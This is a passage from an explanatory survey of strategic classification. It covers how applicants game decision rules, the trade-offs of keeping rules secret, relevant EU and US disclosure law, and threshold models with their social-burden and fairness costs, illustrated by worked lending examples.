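The drawback is that harmless content can no longer count in a program's favour. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotonic detector, by Incer and colleagues, whose detection rate was about 13% lower as a result. Herzog and colleagues designed their own detector to avoid this loss. Ordinary detectors add up the evidence, so four harmless features worth −1 each can outweigh a suspicious one worth +3. The new detector represents each feature as a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position across all the features, so harmless features can't cancel a suspicious one. A monotonic final stage then turns those values into a score. The detector also reads the text of each feature, which lets it use features that first appeared after training. In the data, 85% of the distinct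 features in the test period were absent from the training year.

Herzog and colleagues evaluated the detector on 224,965 Google Play apps spanning four years. None of their five types of attack got past it, and they report that it matched the best existing detectors when nobody was attacking. If other researchers confirm this, the 13% loss came from one design and doesn't apply to monotonic models in general. But the guarantee covers only additions, so it doesn't apply when an attacker removes or disguises code.

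Lending lacks the asymmetry that makes monotonic rules work, because applicants can easily raise their reported assets, and higher assets count in their favour. To get the same guarantee, the lender would have to ensure that reporting more assets never improves the score, and so give up assets as evidence of a good borrower. Monotonic rules suit features that people can't easily change in their own favour, such as missed payments on a credit record that borrowers can't edit.

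### Features that cause the outcome

Some police departments flag officers who use force more than a set number of times within a period such as 90 days. In a 2016 discussion of such systems for the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, Ghani reports that departments worried officers near the limit would be careful until older incidents dropped out of the count. He also describes school districts that feared teachers would inflate maths grades to lower their pupils' predicted risk of dropping out. He thinks changing behaviour in response to such systems is fine if it means doing the right thing. An officer who avoids unjustified force does some good, even if only for a few weeks, but inflating a grade doesn't help a pupil graduate.

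In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when a rule can make useful effort a person's best choice. One of their examples is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. The table uses invented numbers for what an hour of each activity adds to the student's marks.

| One hour of | Test points | Homework points | Grade from test alone | Grade from the average |
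|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it faster than studying does. If the grade is the average of both marks, studying raises it faster because it improves both marks at once, although each form of cheating is still the faster way to raise a single mark. A student who wanted to add 2 points to each mark by cheating and copying would need an hour and twenty minutes.

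More generally, a rule can induce a certain mix of efforts only if people have no way to reach the same features with less effort. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, the student could get the same result dishonestly in 40 minutes, and no choice of weights would make him study. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that if any rule that rewards higher features can induce a mix of efforts, some weighted sum of the features can too.

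In the earlier loan example, putting all the weight on the credential, which applicants can earn but can't forge, helps the lender only if earning it makes people more likely to repay. Suppose the credential is a certificate from a course on household budgeting, and past borrowers who had it repaid more often. The course may have taught them to manage money, or careful people may both take such courses and repay their loans. The records could look the same either way. If the course taught them to manage money, rewarding the certificate produces better borrowers. Otherwise, applicants spend time and money on a course that doesn't change their chance of repaying, so they are gaming the rule even though every certificate is genuine.

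*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) defines a change in a feature as improvement if it changes the outcome, and as gaming if it doesn't. The paper proves that any procedure for finding rules that induce improvement must solve a causal inference problem. In the example, a lender with a method that always chose a rule that made borrowers more likely to repay could learn from the chosen rule whether the course causes repayment.

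Explaining the model can't supply this knowledge. Permutation importance and Shapley values measure how the model's output depends on the certificate, and would be the same in both cases. The lender could find out by experiment, for example by offering the course free to randomly chosen borrowers and comparing repayment. It could also learn from changing its own rule, since a new weight on the certificate prompts more people to take the course, and the lender can see whether they repay. *Gaming Helps!* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows how a decider can learn from such responses which features cause the outcome. The lender would have to wait for loans to come due, and would make some bad ones in the meantime.

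### Improvement over several stages

When a decision happens only once, a person who can raise a single score by either gaming or real improvement chooses whichever is easier, usually gaming. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows that repeated decisions can change this, because the person has to fake a figure again each time, while part of a real improvement lasts.

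Suppose a unit of improvement costs *c*₊ and a unit of gaming costs *c*₋. A share *γ* of any improvement lasts until the next decision, and the person weighs a cost at that decision as *β* times the same cost today, where *β* is a fraction. One unit of improvement now saves him from making *γ* units next time, which is worth *βγc*₊ today, so the net cost per unit of improvement is (1 − *βγ*)*c*₊. If this is more than *c*₋, he never improves, whatever thresholds the decider sets.

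In the loan example, raising income costs 0.8 per point and overstating it costs 0.3. If *β* and *γ* are both 0.8, the net cost of raising income is 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288, just below the cost of overstating it. If only 70% of the improvement lasts, the net cost is 0.352 and the applicant continues to overstate his income. Even in the first case, the calculation shows only that a lender might be able to induce improvement.

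Huang and colleagues model a series of levels with rising thresholds and rewards, such as a path from a starter credit card to a mortgage. People move up when they pass the next threshold and down when they fall below their own. Reaching a level also improves the person somewhat, as when a good exam result brings a student more attention from the teacher. If the thresholds are too low, people game their way up and rely on this boost for the rest. If they are too high, staying at a level honestly takes more effort than the reward justifies. Huang and colleagues put each threshold at the point where the boost from a level exactly offsets the loss of skill over time. They prove that people can then reach any level through honest effort alone, provided that the rewards are high enough and gaming isn't too easy.

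They tested the model in a simulation that used real credit scores for people's starting points and assumed everything else. When improvement cost 1.5 and gaming cost 0.4, the net cost of improvement was 0.54, so nobody had a reason to improve. The best design then gave the decider about a sixth of the value it gave under three other sets of costs where improvement could be worthwhile.

The design also failed when the decider misjudged people. If the decider overestimated by 10% the share of improvement that lasts, everyone was gaming in the end and the decider lost 82% of the value. Overestimating people's patience by 30% also led everyone to game. Overestimating the cost of gaming by 30% did much less harm, with a 12% loss and no gaming at the end. Lenders can't observe applicants' patience or how long their improvements last, so they would need to guess low on both.

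*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) studies a series of levels where chance affects the decision and the classifier sometimes declines to decide. It finds that a person who never games does better in the long run than one who never improves, if the steps between thresholds are small enough. The result fails when gaming costs much less than improvement, and in the main simulation gaming and improvement cost almost the same, 0.75 and 0.80 per unit.

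In this simulation, however, the classifier became less accurate when people gamed most of the time and improved occasionally than when they only gamed, because the occasional improvement took them to more levels at which they could cheat. The mathematical analysis covers only people who look one step ahead, but in a further simulation, people who looked further ahead also improved more than they gamed in some cases. Neither model has yet been tested on real applicants.

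### Faked causes and useful proxies

Some gaming is still possible when a model relies on features that are costly to change or that cause the outcome. A costly feature deters gaming only while changing it costs more than the decision is worth. A decider therefore needs to know how much each feature costs to change, as well as which features cost more, and economists have measured these costs in at least one setting, phone use in Kenya.

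Income causes repayment, but the applicant in the loan example can overstate his income more easily than he can raise it, so applicants would still game the model if the lender replaced reported assets with reported income. Using a causal feature leads people to improve only if the feature is harder to fake than to change.

Ghani suggests designing features so that faking them achieves less, for example by replacing a pupil's average grade with the pupil's rank. If pupils are ranked within one teacher's class, raising every grade by the same amount doesn't change their ranks. If they are ranked across the whole school, a teacher can still move her pupils up by inflating their grades when other teachers don't.

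Dropping a feature that people can fake can also hurt those who report it honestly. Suppose 100 applicants have the same income and work history. Half have savings and repay 95% of the time, while the other half have none and repay 75% of the time. The lender accepts any group that it expects to repay at least 90% of the time. If everyone reports honestly, it accepts the 50 savers. If it stops asking about savings because applicants might lie, it sees one group with an expected repayment rate of 85% and refuses all 100, including the savers.

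If the lender keeps the question and a share *f* of those without savings claim to have them, the people who report savings repay at an average rate of (47.5 + 37.5*f*) / (50 + 50*f*). This rate is at least 90% as long as *f* is no greater than one third. Up to that level, the lender does better by its own standard to keep the feature despite some gaming, and the savers keep their loans. If *f* is higher, reported savings no longer distinguish good risks from bad ones well enough, and the savers lose their loans whether or not the lender asks. If the lender can check some of the claims, it can keep using the feature even when more people are willing to lie.

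## Keeping the decision rule secret

A lender that wants to keep asking applicants about their savings can refuse to say how much the answer affects its decision. Credit bureaus, fraud teams and tax authorities keep their rules secret, and many argue that people would game a published rule. Security engineers call this *security through obscurity*, usually as a criticism, because the protection ends once somebody works out the secret.

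### The case for secrecy

The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to decide which to inspect, and it keeps both the formula and the scores secret. Cofone and Strandburg report the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's reasoning that if the criteria became public, everyone who didn't meet them would know they could cheat with little risk. Credit card companies argue similarly that a thief who expects the bank to watch for large payments will try to guess what amount will pass, so the companies hide their methods and change them often. Reddit published most of its code but withheld the part that protects its voting system from spam programs.

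Automated decisions may need secrecy more than human ones do. A human interviewer who notices that every candidate has started wearing a suit can stop giving credit for suits, but a model keeps giving the same score to the same inputs until somebody changes it. One model may also replace hundreds of interviewers, so a trick that works on it once will work wherever that model is used.

Retraining is supposed to deal with whatever people do find out about the rule. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes a cycle in which people change their behaviour to get better treatment and the decider then corrects the algorithm. If the decider changes the rule faster than people can learn it, their knowledge is always out of date. This suits card fraud, where criminals and banks both act daily, better than it suits lending. Retraining changes a rule only as far as the data have changed,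 so if income still predicts repayment as it did last year, the new model will reward income much as the old one did.

Secrecy can also discourage honest effort. In the earlier loan example, the applicant could overstate his assets at a cost of 0.2 or earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, and acceptance was worth 1. If he thinks either would get him the loan with probability *p*, overstating assets is worth *p* − 0.2 and the credential is worth *p* − 0.6. When *p* is between 0.2 and 0.6, he expects to gain from overstating his assets but to lose from earning the credential. The lender would do better to announce that the credential counts and say nothing about assets.

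### How people learn a secret rule

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) quotes a warning from the researchers who introduced strategic classification in 2016 that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", since information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. The paper also cites OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that collected data from the public in order to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring system. Skylight Cyber found the weakness in Cylance's antivirus product without a published rule to work from, and job applicants try to game screening systems that they can't see.

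### Which parts of a rule people can exploit

Cofone and Strandburg accept that disclosure sometimes leads to gaming, but argue that it does so far less often than deciders claim. They divide a model's reliance on proxies into three tiers and illustrate them with their imaginary parole model.

| Tier | Example | Can people exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data stand in for a person's real features | A file may miscount arrests or omit informal work | Rarely, if the data come from third parties |
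| Features stand in for the outcome that the model predicts | Arrests, jobs and conduct in prison predict rearrest | Sometimes, by changing behaviour |
| The predicted outcome stands in for what the decider cares about | Rearrest stands in for violent crime | No, because the decider chooses it |

A parole board could therefore announce that its model predicts rearrest, and the announcement would not help any prisoner game the model. It would let the public debate whether rearrest is a fair substitute for violent crime. The board could also show each prisoner his own file so he could correct mistakes in it.

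People can game a model by changing their behaviour only in the middle tier, and even there many features are hard to game this way. Cofone and Strandburg borrow a distinction from signalling theory between *signals*, which people can influence, and *indices*, which they can't. Their example of an index is height in a model that selects people to restock shelves. A short applicant who learns that height counts can't make herself taller, but she can point out that short people are better at filling the lower shelves. People could change other features but find them too useful to give up. A drug smuggler who learns that last-minute cash tickets look suspicious could book two weeks ahead by card, but he would leave a data trail and might not know his plans that early.

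Disclosure also adds little when people can already guess which features the rule uses. For example, a loan applicant who is asked about his assets can infer that they probably affect the decision.

Cofone and Strandburg would discount the gaming argument for secrecy unless the proxy is only loosely tied to the quality the decider wants to measure and people could, in practice, game the disclosed features. Even then, the benefits of disclosure may outweigh the harm from gaming. They add that deciders have their own motives for secrecy, such as hiding bias or a cheap and unreliable proxy. A software company that screens applicants by the computer magazines they subscribe to has good reason to hide this. If it used grades in software engineering instead, it could publish the rule and benefit when students worked harder.

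Cofone and Strandburg suggest disclosing the features but not the weights. Hiding the weights does little to protect a single feature that is easy to fake. An applicant who knows that more assets are better can overstate them without knowing the weight, and by a wide margin if overstating is easy. Cofone and Strandburg say that Canadian banks have disclosed their mortgage criteria since 2008 without visible gaming, because people can't game features such as income, employment and liquid assets. They give no data for this, and applicants can overstate all three unless the bank checks. Their article clarifies when disclosure could matter but doesn't measure its effect, which a later field experiment in Kenya did.

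### Publishing examples far from the threshold

A lender can explain its model by publishing anonymised past applications with the decision on each. *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) proposes withholding the cases close to the decision boundary. Only people near the boundary can flip the decision with a small change, so only they gain from knowing exactly where it lies.

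A hypothetical lender accepts anyone who scores at least 60 out of 100 on a single feature. It publishes a refusal at 55 and an acceptance at 65, so applicants know the threshold is between the two. An applicant at 58 who considers every value in that range equally likely estimates his chance of acceptance at 30%. If he inflates his score to 63, his estimate rises to 80%, a gain of 50 percentage points. If the lender instead published only cases at 40 and below or at 80 and above, he would estimate his chance at 45% with his real score and 57.5% with the inflated one, a gain of only 12.5 points.

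Inflating a figure by *m* within the gap between the highest published refusal, *x*⁻, and the lowest published acceptance, *x*⁺, raises the perceived chance of acceptance by *m* / (*x*⁺ − *x*⁻). Yan and Zhang assume that people misreport only if this gain exceeds a level that makes the cost and risk worthwhile. If that level is 20 percentage points and nobody can inflate a figure by more than 5 points, the gap must be at least 25 points wide to deter misreporting. The lender can then publish every case more than 12.5 points from its threshold.

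With several features, the lender draws a random sample from all the rules that fit the published examples and counts how many accept a person before and after a change. It then looks for the smallest set of cases it must withhold. The search is quick if withholding more cases always makes people less certain. Yan and Zhang prove that this condition holds for a simple family of linear rules, with people spread evenly over all combinations of features, and show that it can fail in other settings. On real data sets, certainty fell fairly steadily as they withheld more cases.

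Margin-distancing works only against small changes. Someone who can inflate his figure by 45 points can go from a certain refusal at 38 to a certain acceptance at 83, even with the wider gap. Yan and Zhang's theorems imply that in a model with many features, the lender must withhold nearly all its examples unless people can make only very small changes. The method also rules out counterfactual explanations, because each one reveals a point on the boundary. It gives the least informative explanations to applicants who narrowly missed, who are the ones who need them most.

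### Publishing several possible rules

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study a decider that publishes a set of possible rules and privately uses one of them. Their example is an employer who announces that a coding interview will cover either problem-solving or the fundamentals of algorithms, but doesn't say which. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume people plan for the worst case, so a candidate prepares only if doing so guarantees success under every published rule.

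An invented example shows how this can help the employer. It wants people who are strong in at least one of the two topics, and it has privately chosen algorithms as the interview topic. The job is worth 1 to a candidate. Cramming for a topic takes effort equal to 0.6 on the same scale and gets anyone through an interview on it.

| Candidate | Employer announces algorithms | Employer announces both possibilities |
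|---|---|---|
| Strong in both | passes at no cost | passes at no cost |
| Strong in algorithms only | passes at no cost | crams problem-solving and passes, cost 0.6 |
| Strong in problem-solving only | crams algorithms and passes, cost 0.6 | crams algorithms and passes, cost 0.6 |
| Weak in both | crams algorithms and passes, cost 0.6 | would have to pay 1.2, so doesn't cram and fails |

Everyone can pass if the topic is announced, but naming only the two possible topics keeps out just the people who are weak in both, because they alone would have to cram twice. However, candidates who are strong only in algorithms then spend 0.6 on preparation they didn't need.

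The same thing happens in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model when the rules are weighted sums. A single weighted sum of two features divides people along a straight line. The people who find it worth the effort to satisfy several such rules at once fall in a region with corners, so the decider can separate groups that no straight line could.

Hikri and Rosenfeld used simulated people with two features to test the effect of publishing several possible rules. A rule trained without regard to gaming classified 62.9% correctly once people responded to it, and a rule trained to account for gaming and published in full classified 88.4% correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when two possible rules were published and 99.2% when three were. The simulation favoured the method because three linear rules determined which people were qualified, so the results show that ambiguity can help a great deal but don't show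 that it usually will.

More secrecy is not always better, even in this model. Hiding only the threshold has the same effect as making every change harder, which can't raise the best accuracy the rule could reach. Hikri and Rosenfeld also used census data from Alabama to predict whether people had jobs, and simulated how people would respond to the rule. Accuracy rose as they allowed more ambiguity, then levelled off before the ambiguity reached the limit they had set. When they instead trained a rule for full transparency and made it vague afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than a coin toss on that sample.

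The results assume that people prepare for the worst case. A candidate who is strong only in problem-solving and thinks both topics equally likely would expect to gain 0.5 by doing nothing and 0.4 by cramming, so he wouldn't cram, and the employer would lose someone it wanted. Ambiguity is also hard to maintain when the decider uses the same rule repeatedly, because successful and unsuccessful applicants can compare their applications. It therefore suits an exam that changes each year better than a credit score.

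### How secrecy can hurt the decider

Ghalme and colleagues studied a lender that designs its decision rule to withstand gaming and keeps the rule secret. They define the *price of opacity* as the lender's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. If the difference is positive, the lender would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

Keeping the rule secret can cause a lender to make more mistakes. Suppose that only people with a true score of 60 or more will repay, and that anyone can inflate their score by up to 10 points. The lender expects this and sets its threshold at 70. If applicants know the threshold, everyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes.

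Suppose the lender keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe that it is 68 when it is really 70. Those with true scores from 58 to 68 inflate to exactly 68, and the lender refuses them. Those between 68 and 70 think they already qualify, so they change nothing, and the lender refuses them too. Because of a 2-point mistake, the lender loses every good borrower between 60 and 70. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants believe that the threshold is 72, only those between 60 and 62 give up and lose their loans.

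Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes because of secrecy is refused instead of accepted. Secrecy therefore prevents errors on the unqualified people in this group and causes errors on the qualified ones. The lender would have wrongly accepted all the unqualified ones under a published rule, so their share of applicants can't exceed that rule's error rate, *e*. If the group is a share *g* of applicants, secrecy raises the error rate by at least *g* − 2*e*, an increase called the price of opacity. With an error rate of 5% and a group of 12%, the increase is at least 2 percentage points.

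Ghalme and colleagues estimated how much secrecy raised a lender's error rate, using 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper and simulated applicants who inferred the rule from other people's results. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points of error when each applicant saw only a few results, and about 4 when each saw 4,096. When applicants saw few results, the lender refused about half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under a published rule. People with few connections on the platform were worse off because they had fewer results to learn from. One simulated applicant would have got her loan by reporting her true figures, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her figures and was refused.

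Ghalme and colleagues simulated the applicants' behaviour and took the "correct" decisions from Prosper's own risk scores rather than from repayment. Secrecy can also reduce a lender's errors, as it did in some of their experiments. A secretive lender could adjust its threshold if it knew how applicants would guess the rule, but secrecy makes their guesses harder to predict. The case against secrecy therefore applies most to a lender that raises its threshold to allow for gaming and then hides it, and less to a fraud team whose honest customers never need to change anything.

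### What the law lets a decider withhold

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits secrecy about fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it collects their data, whether from them or from others, and Article 15 lets people request this information later. The regulation's preamble protects trade secrets, but this protection should not lead to a refusal of all information. Article 23 lets governments restrict these rights by law for purposes such as tax collection and fighting crime.

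The Court of Justice of the European Union considered these limits in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached her score, it cited a trade secret. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should get the formula and the value assigned to each of her features. The Court of Justice required an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied, but not the algorithm itself. It suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which margin-distancing would withhold.

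A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides what the person requesting it may see, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. Companies can therefore still withhold a formula from the public, but can't decide alone that the risk of gaming justifies secrecy. The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

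US lenders that refuse credit must send an adverse-action notice with the specific main reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary doesn't require them to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can name length of residence without saying how many years would have been enough. This is close to Cofone and Strandburg's proposal to disclose features but not weights, though the notice covers only the features that mattered most to the refusal.

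California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for automated systems that replace or largely replace human judgement in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people in advance how the system works and, on request, explain how it reached a decision about them. The rules let businesses withhold trade secrets, as well as information that would weaken their defences against fraud or deception. The second exception comes close to explicitly covering information that would help people game the system.

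The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess credit or select job applicants. Article 13 requires the supplier to give the organisation that uses the system enough information to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, where other EU law doesn't already provide one. Article 15 requires systems to be accurate and robust, and to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including through inputs designed to cause mistakes. An inflated salary may not count as such an input, because the model scores it as it would a true salary of the same amount.

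The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review reports that the date for systems used in employment and credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Until then, European loan applicants must rely mainly on the GDPR for an explanation.

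## Choosing a rule that anticipates how people will respond

A lender that expects gaming can raise its threshold to compensate, but it has to decide by how much. Strategic classification began as a theory of how to make such choices.

According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), Brückner and Scheffer were among the first to treat the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. Their 2011 paper, written with spam filtering in mind, dealt with a narrow family of linear rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the general model that most later work uses, and illustrates it with school admissions. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well, so a school could use the number of books to choose pupils, and parents could respond by filling the attic with books that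 nobody reads.

### The formal model

The decider first publishes a rule *f*, which gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. A person with features *x* can then change them to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′). The person's *best response* is the change that leaves them best off:

Δ(*x*) = argmax over *x*′ of [ *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′) ]

Here "argmax" means the *x*′ that makes the bracket as large as possible. Acceptance is worth 1, so someone the rule would refuse changes their features only if the lowest cost of getting accepted is at most 1. Hardt and colleagues score refusal as −1, which raises the gain from acceptance to 2 but changes nothing else.

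Ordinary training looks for the rule that is right most often about the features people have now. In strategic classification, the decider looks for the rule that will be right most often after people have responded to it:

maximise over *f*: Pr[ *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*) ]

The term *h*(*x*) is the person's true qualification, which depends on their original features. Changing those features does not make anyone better qualified, so the model covers only gaming. Ghalme and colleagues point out that the model also assumes people know the rule exactly.

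The best rule is easy to find when costs are *separable*. In the simplest case, every set of features has a price, and a person who moves to a more expensive set pays the difference. For example, a family with 50 books pays for 50 more to reach 100. Moving between sets with the same price is free, so treating them differently achieves nothing. The decider can therefore score people by price alone and only has to choose the threshold. To choose it, Hardt and colleagues try the possible thresholds on past cases and count the mistakes each would produce after people responded.

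In this rule, each feature's weight depends on the cost of changing it, and how well the feature predicts affects only the threshold. A feature that people can change at no cost gets no weight. With separable costs, a person can also offset the cost of raising one feature by lowering another, as a family might sell its car to buy books. This doesn't fit a loan applicant who overstates his assets, because understating his income wouldn't make that any easier.

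### Raising the threshold

Suppose that applicants' true quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that people at 0.5 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 and faking costs 5 per unit added, so nobody will add more than 0.2 to their score. Suppose also that someone who would only break even still fakes.

If the lender sets the threshold at 0.5, everyone from 0.3 up can reach it. The lender then accepts the unqualified people between 0.3 and 0.5, who make up a fifth of all applicants. If it sets the threshold at 0.7, everyone below 0.5 gives up, and the lender accepts everyone else and makes no mistakes.

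But qualified people with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 must now inflate them to be accepted. Doing so uses up half the value of acceptance for someone at 0.6 and all of it for someone at 0.5, who ends up no better off than if the lender had refused him. A qualified person in this range who is too honest to inflate his score doesn't get the loan.

The higher threshold doesn't reduce faking either. A fifth of applicants fake under each threshold, at an average cost of 0.5. They are all unqualified when the threshold is 0.5 (apart from anyone exactly on the line) and all qualified when it is 0.7.

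### The burden on qualified people

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, criticise earlier work for considering only the decider's accuracy. They define the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to be accepted:

*B*(*f*) = E[ min *c*(*x*, *x*′) over all *x*′ with *f*(*x*′) = 1 | qualified ]

The average includes people who already pass, whose cost is zero, and people who would give up because the cost is too high. In the example, it works out as follows.

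| Threshold | Unqualified people accepted (share of all applicants) | Qualified people who must fake (share of all applicants) | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |

Milli and colleagues prove that any threshold more accurate than the one that ignores gaming must increase the social burden. The proof requires that features indicating a better chance of repayment always take more effort or money to reach, and that moving to worse ones takes none. The lender can still choose from a range of reasonable thresholds, here from 0.5 to 0.7. Above 0.7, both the lender and applicants are worse off, because the burden continues to rise and the lender starts refusing qualified people who can't reach the threshold.

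A threshold inside the range may be the best compromise. In the example, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 removes half of the mistakes for a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues describe an aid organisation after a disaster, which can't afford to help everyone who games its rule but shouldn't place a heavy burden on people in need. They also suggest raising a threshold gradually as people learn to game it, since people rarely understand a new rule at once.

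A lender that only retrains its model may also settle on a threshold below 0.7. Suppose the threshold is 0.55. The people who fake have true scores from 0.35 to 0.55, and they all report 0.55. Only a quarter of them are qualified, so a lender that retrained on these applications would raise the threshold to refuse anyone reporting 0.55. At 0.6, half of the people who fake are qualified. Refusing them all would no longer reduce mistakes, so retraining would not raise the threshold further. Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is stable in this sense. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that the stable thresholds form a range with the most accurate one at the top, so a lender that settles lower in the range puts less burden on qualified people.

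The criticism by Milli and colleagues is weaker when a rule leads people to improve. They accept that improvement among unqualified people might justify some burden on qualified people.

### Groups with higher costs

Some people find it harder than others to change the same feature. For example, wealthy people can buy social media followers, while others have to attract them. Suppose that faking costs 5 per unit for group A and 10 for group B, and that both groups have the same distribution of true quality. Members of B can add at most 0.1 to their scores. At a threshold of 0.7, the lender accepts every qualified member of A but refuses qualified members of B whose true quality is between 0.5 and 0.6. The social burden is 0.20 for A and 0.40 for B.

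Milli and colleagues prove that if B's costs are *κ* times A's, and qualified people in both groups have the same features, the gap between the groups' burdens is (*κ* − 1) times A's burden. Raising the threshold to keep out unqualified applicants therefore never narrows this gap, and widens it whenever the higher threshold adds to A's burden.

Milli and colleagues summarise a related 2019 result by Hu and colleagues. When the decider chooses the most accurate rule, it wrongly accepts only members of the advantaged group and wrongly refuses only members of the disadvantaged one. In the example, a lender with a threshold of 0.65 accepts unqualified members of A from 0.45 up and refuses qualified members of B below 0.55. If most applicants belong to A, the lender makes the fewest mistakes at 0.7, where it errs only by refusing qualified members of B.

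Hu and colleagues also found that subsidising the disadvantaged group can make both groups worse off. Suppose that most applicants belong to B, so that the most accurate threshold is 0.6. If free coaching then halves B's costs, the most accurate threshold rises to 0.7. The lender gains, but the social burden rises from 0.05 to 0.20 for A and from 0.10 to 0.20 for B, the group that received the subsidy.

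One group can carry a heavier burden than another even when both face the same costs. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, with 58 as the usual threshold for the best loan rates. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so they typically needed more points to reach a given threshold. Raising the threshold widened the gap in burden at every cost per point the researchers tried. The study used real scores and repayment records but assumed the costs, so it doesn't measure how large the gap is in practice.

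*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that a rule can accept the same share of qualified people in each group and still leave a large gap in social burden. For example, it might refuse a fifth of the qualified people in both groups, but the people refused in one group may be just below the threshold while those refused in the other are far below it.

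Zuo and Khalili (2026) compare individuals instead of groups in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*. With a threshold of 0.7, someone who scores 0.50 pays 1 to reach it and gets the loan, while someone who scores 0.49 pays nothing and is rejected. They prove that any fixed threshold that accepts some people and rejects others creates a jump like this, and they propose drawing the threshold at random. If the lender draws it evenly from 0.6 to 0.8 and announces it before people respond, someone at 0.50 has a 50% chance of acceptance and someone at 0.49 has a 45% chance. But the lender then misjudges about 5% of applicants on average, and a person's result depends partly on luck.

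### When people do not respond as predicted

The case for a higher threshold depends on how many people game the rule. Suppose only a share *s* of applicants are willing to fake, whatever their true quality. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly accepts 20% × *s* of all applicants, and a threshold of 0.7 wrongly refuses 20% × (1 − *s*). The higher threshold makes fewer mistakes only if more than half of applicants would fake. If nobody would, the higher threshold refuses 40% of the qualified people for no benefit.

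*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls this error *over-defence*, because the rule guards against gaming that doesn't happen. In *under-defence*, people change their features more than the decider expected, so the rule accepts some people it should refuse. Lv and colleagues expect both errors because people don't weigh costs and benefits as the best-response formula assumes. They draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices.

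According to this theory, people feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Lv and colleagues set the ratio at 2.25. If applicants in the threshold example gave the cost of faking that much extra weight, they would add at most about 0.09 to their scores instead of 0.2. The lender would then need a threshold of only 0.59, and a threshold of 0.7 would exclude qualified people who scored from 0.5 to 0.61 before faking. People also misjudge probabilities. Under one setting of the formula Lv and colleagues use, an 80% chance of acceptance feels like 60% and a 5% chance feels like about 13%, which can tempt people to try even when they are unlikely to succeed. People also judge their own position only roughly, as a student leaving an exam might guess a mark of "70 to 80".

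Lv and colleagues trained one rule for rational people and another for people with these biases, and tested both on six data sets with simulated responses. In the mixed population, 20% of people were rational. The results for the credit data were:

| Simulated people | Accuracy of the rule for rational people | Accuracy of the rule for biased people |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 76.1% | 77.0% |
| Biased | 69.5% | 82.4% |
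| Mixed | 72.1% | 79.1% |

Across the six data sets, the rule for rational people lost 5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy when people were biased. The other rule was 9 to 13 points more accurate on biased people and 4 to 9 points more accurate on the mixed population.

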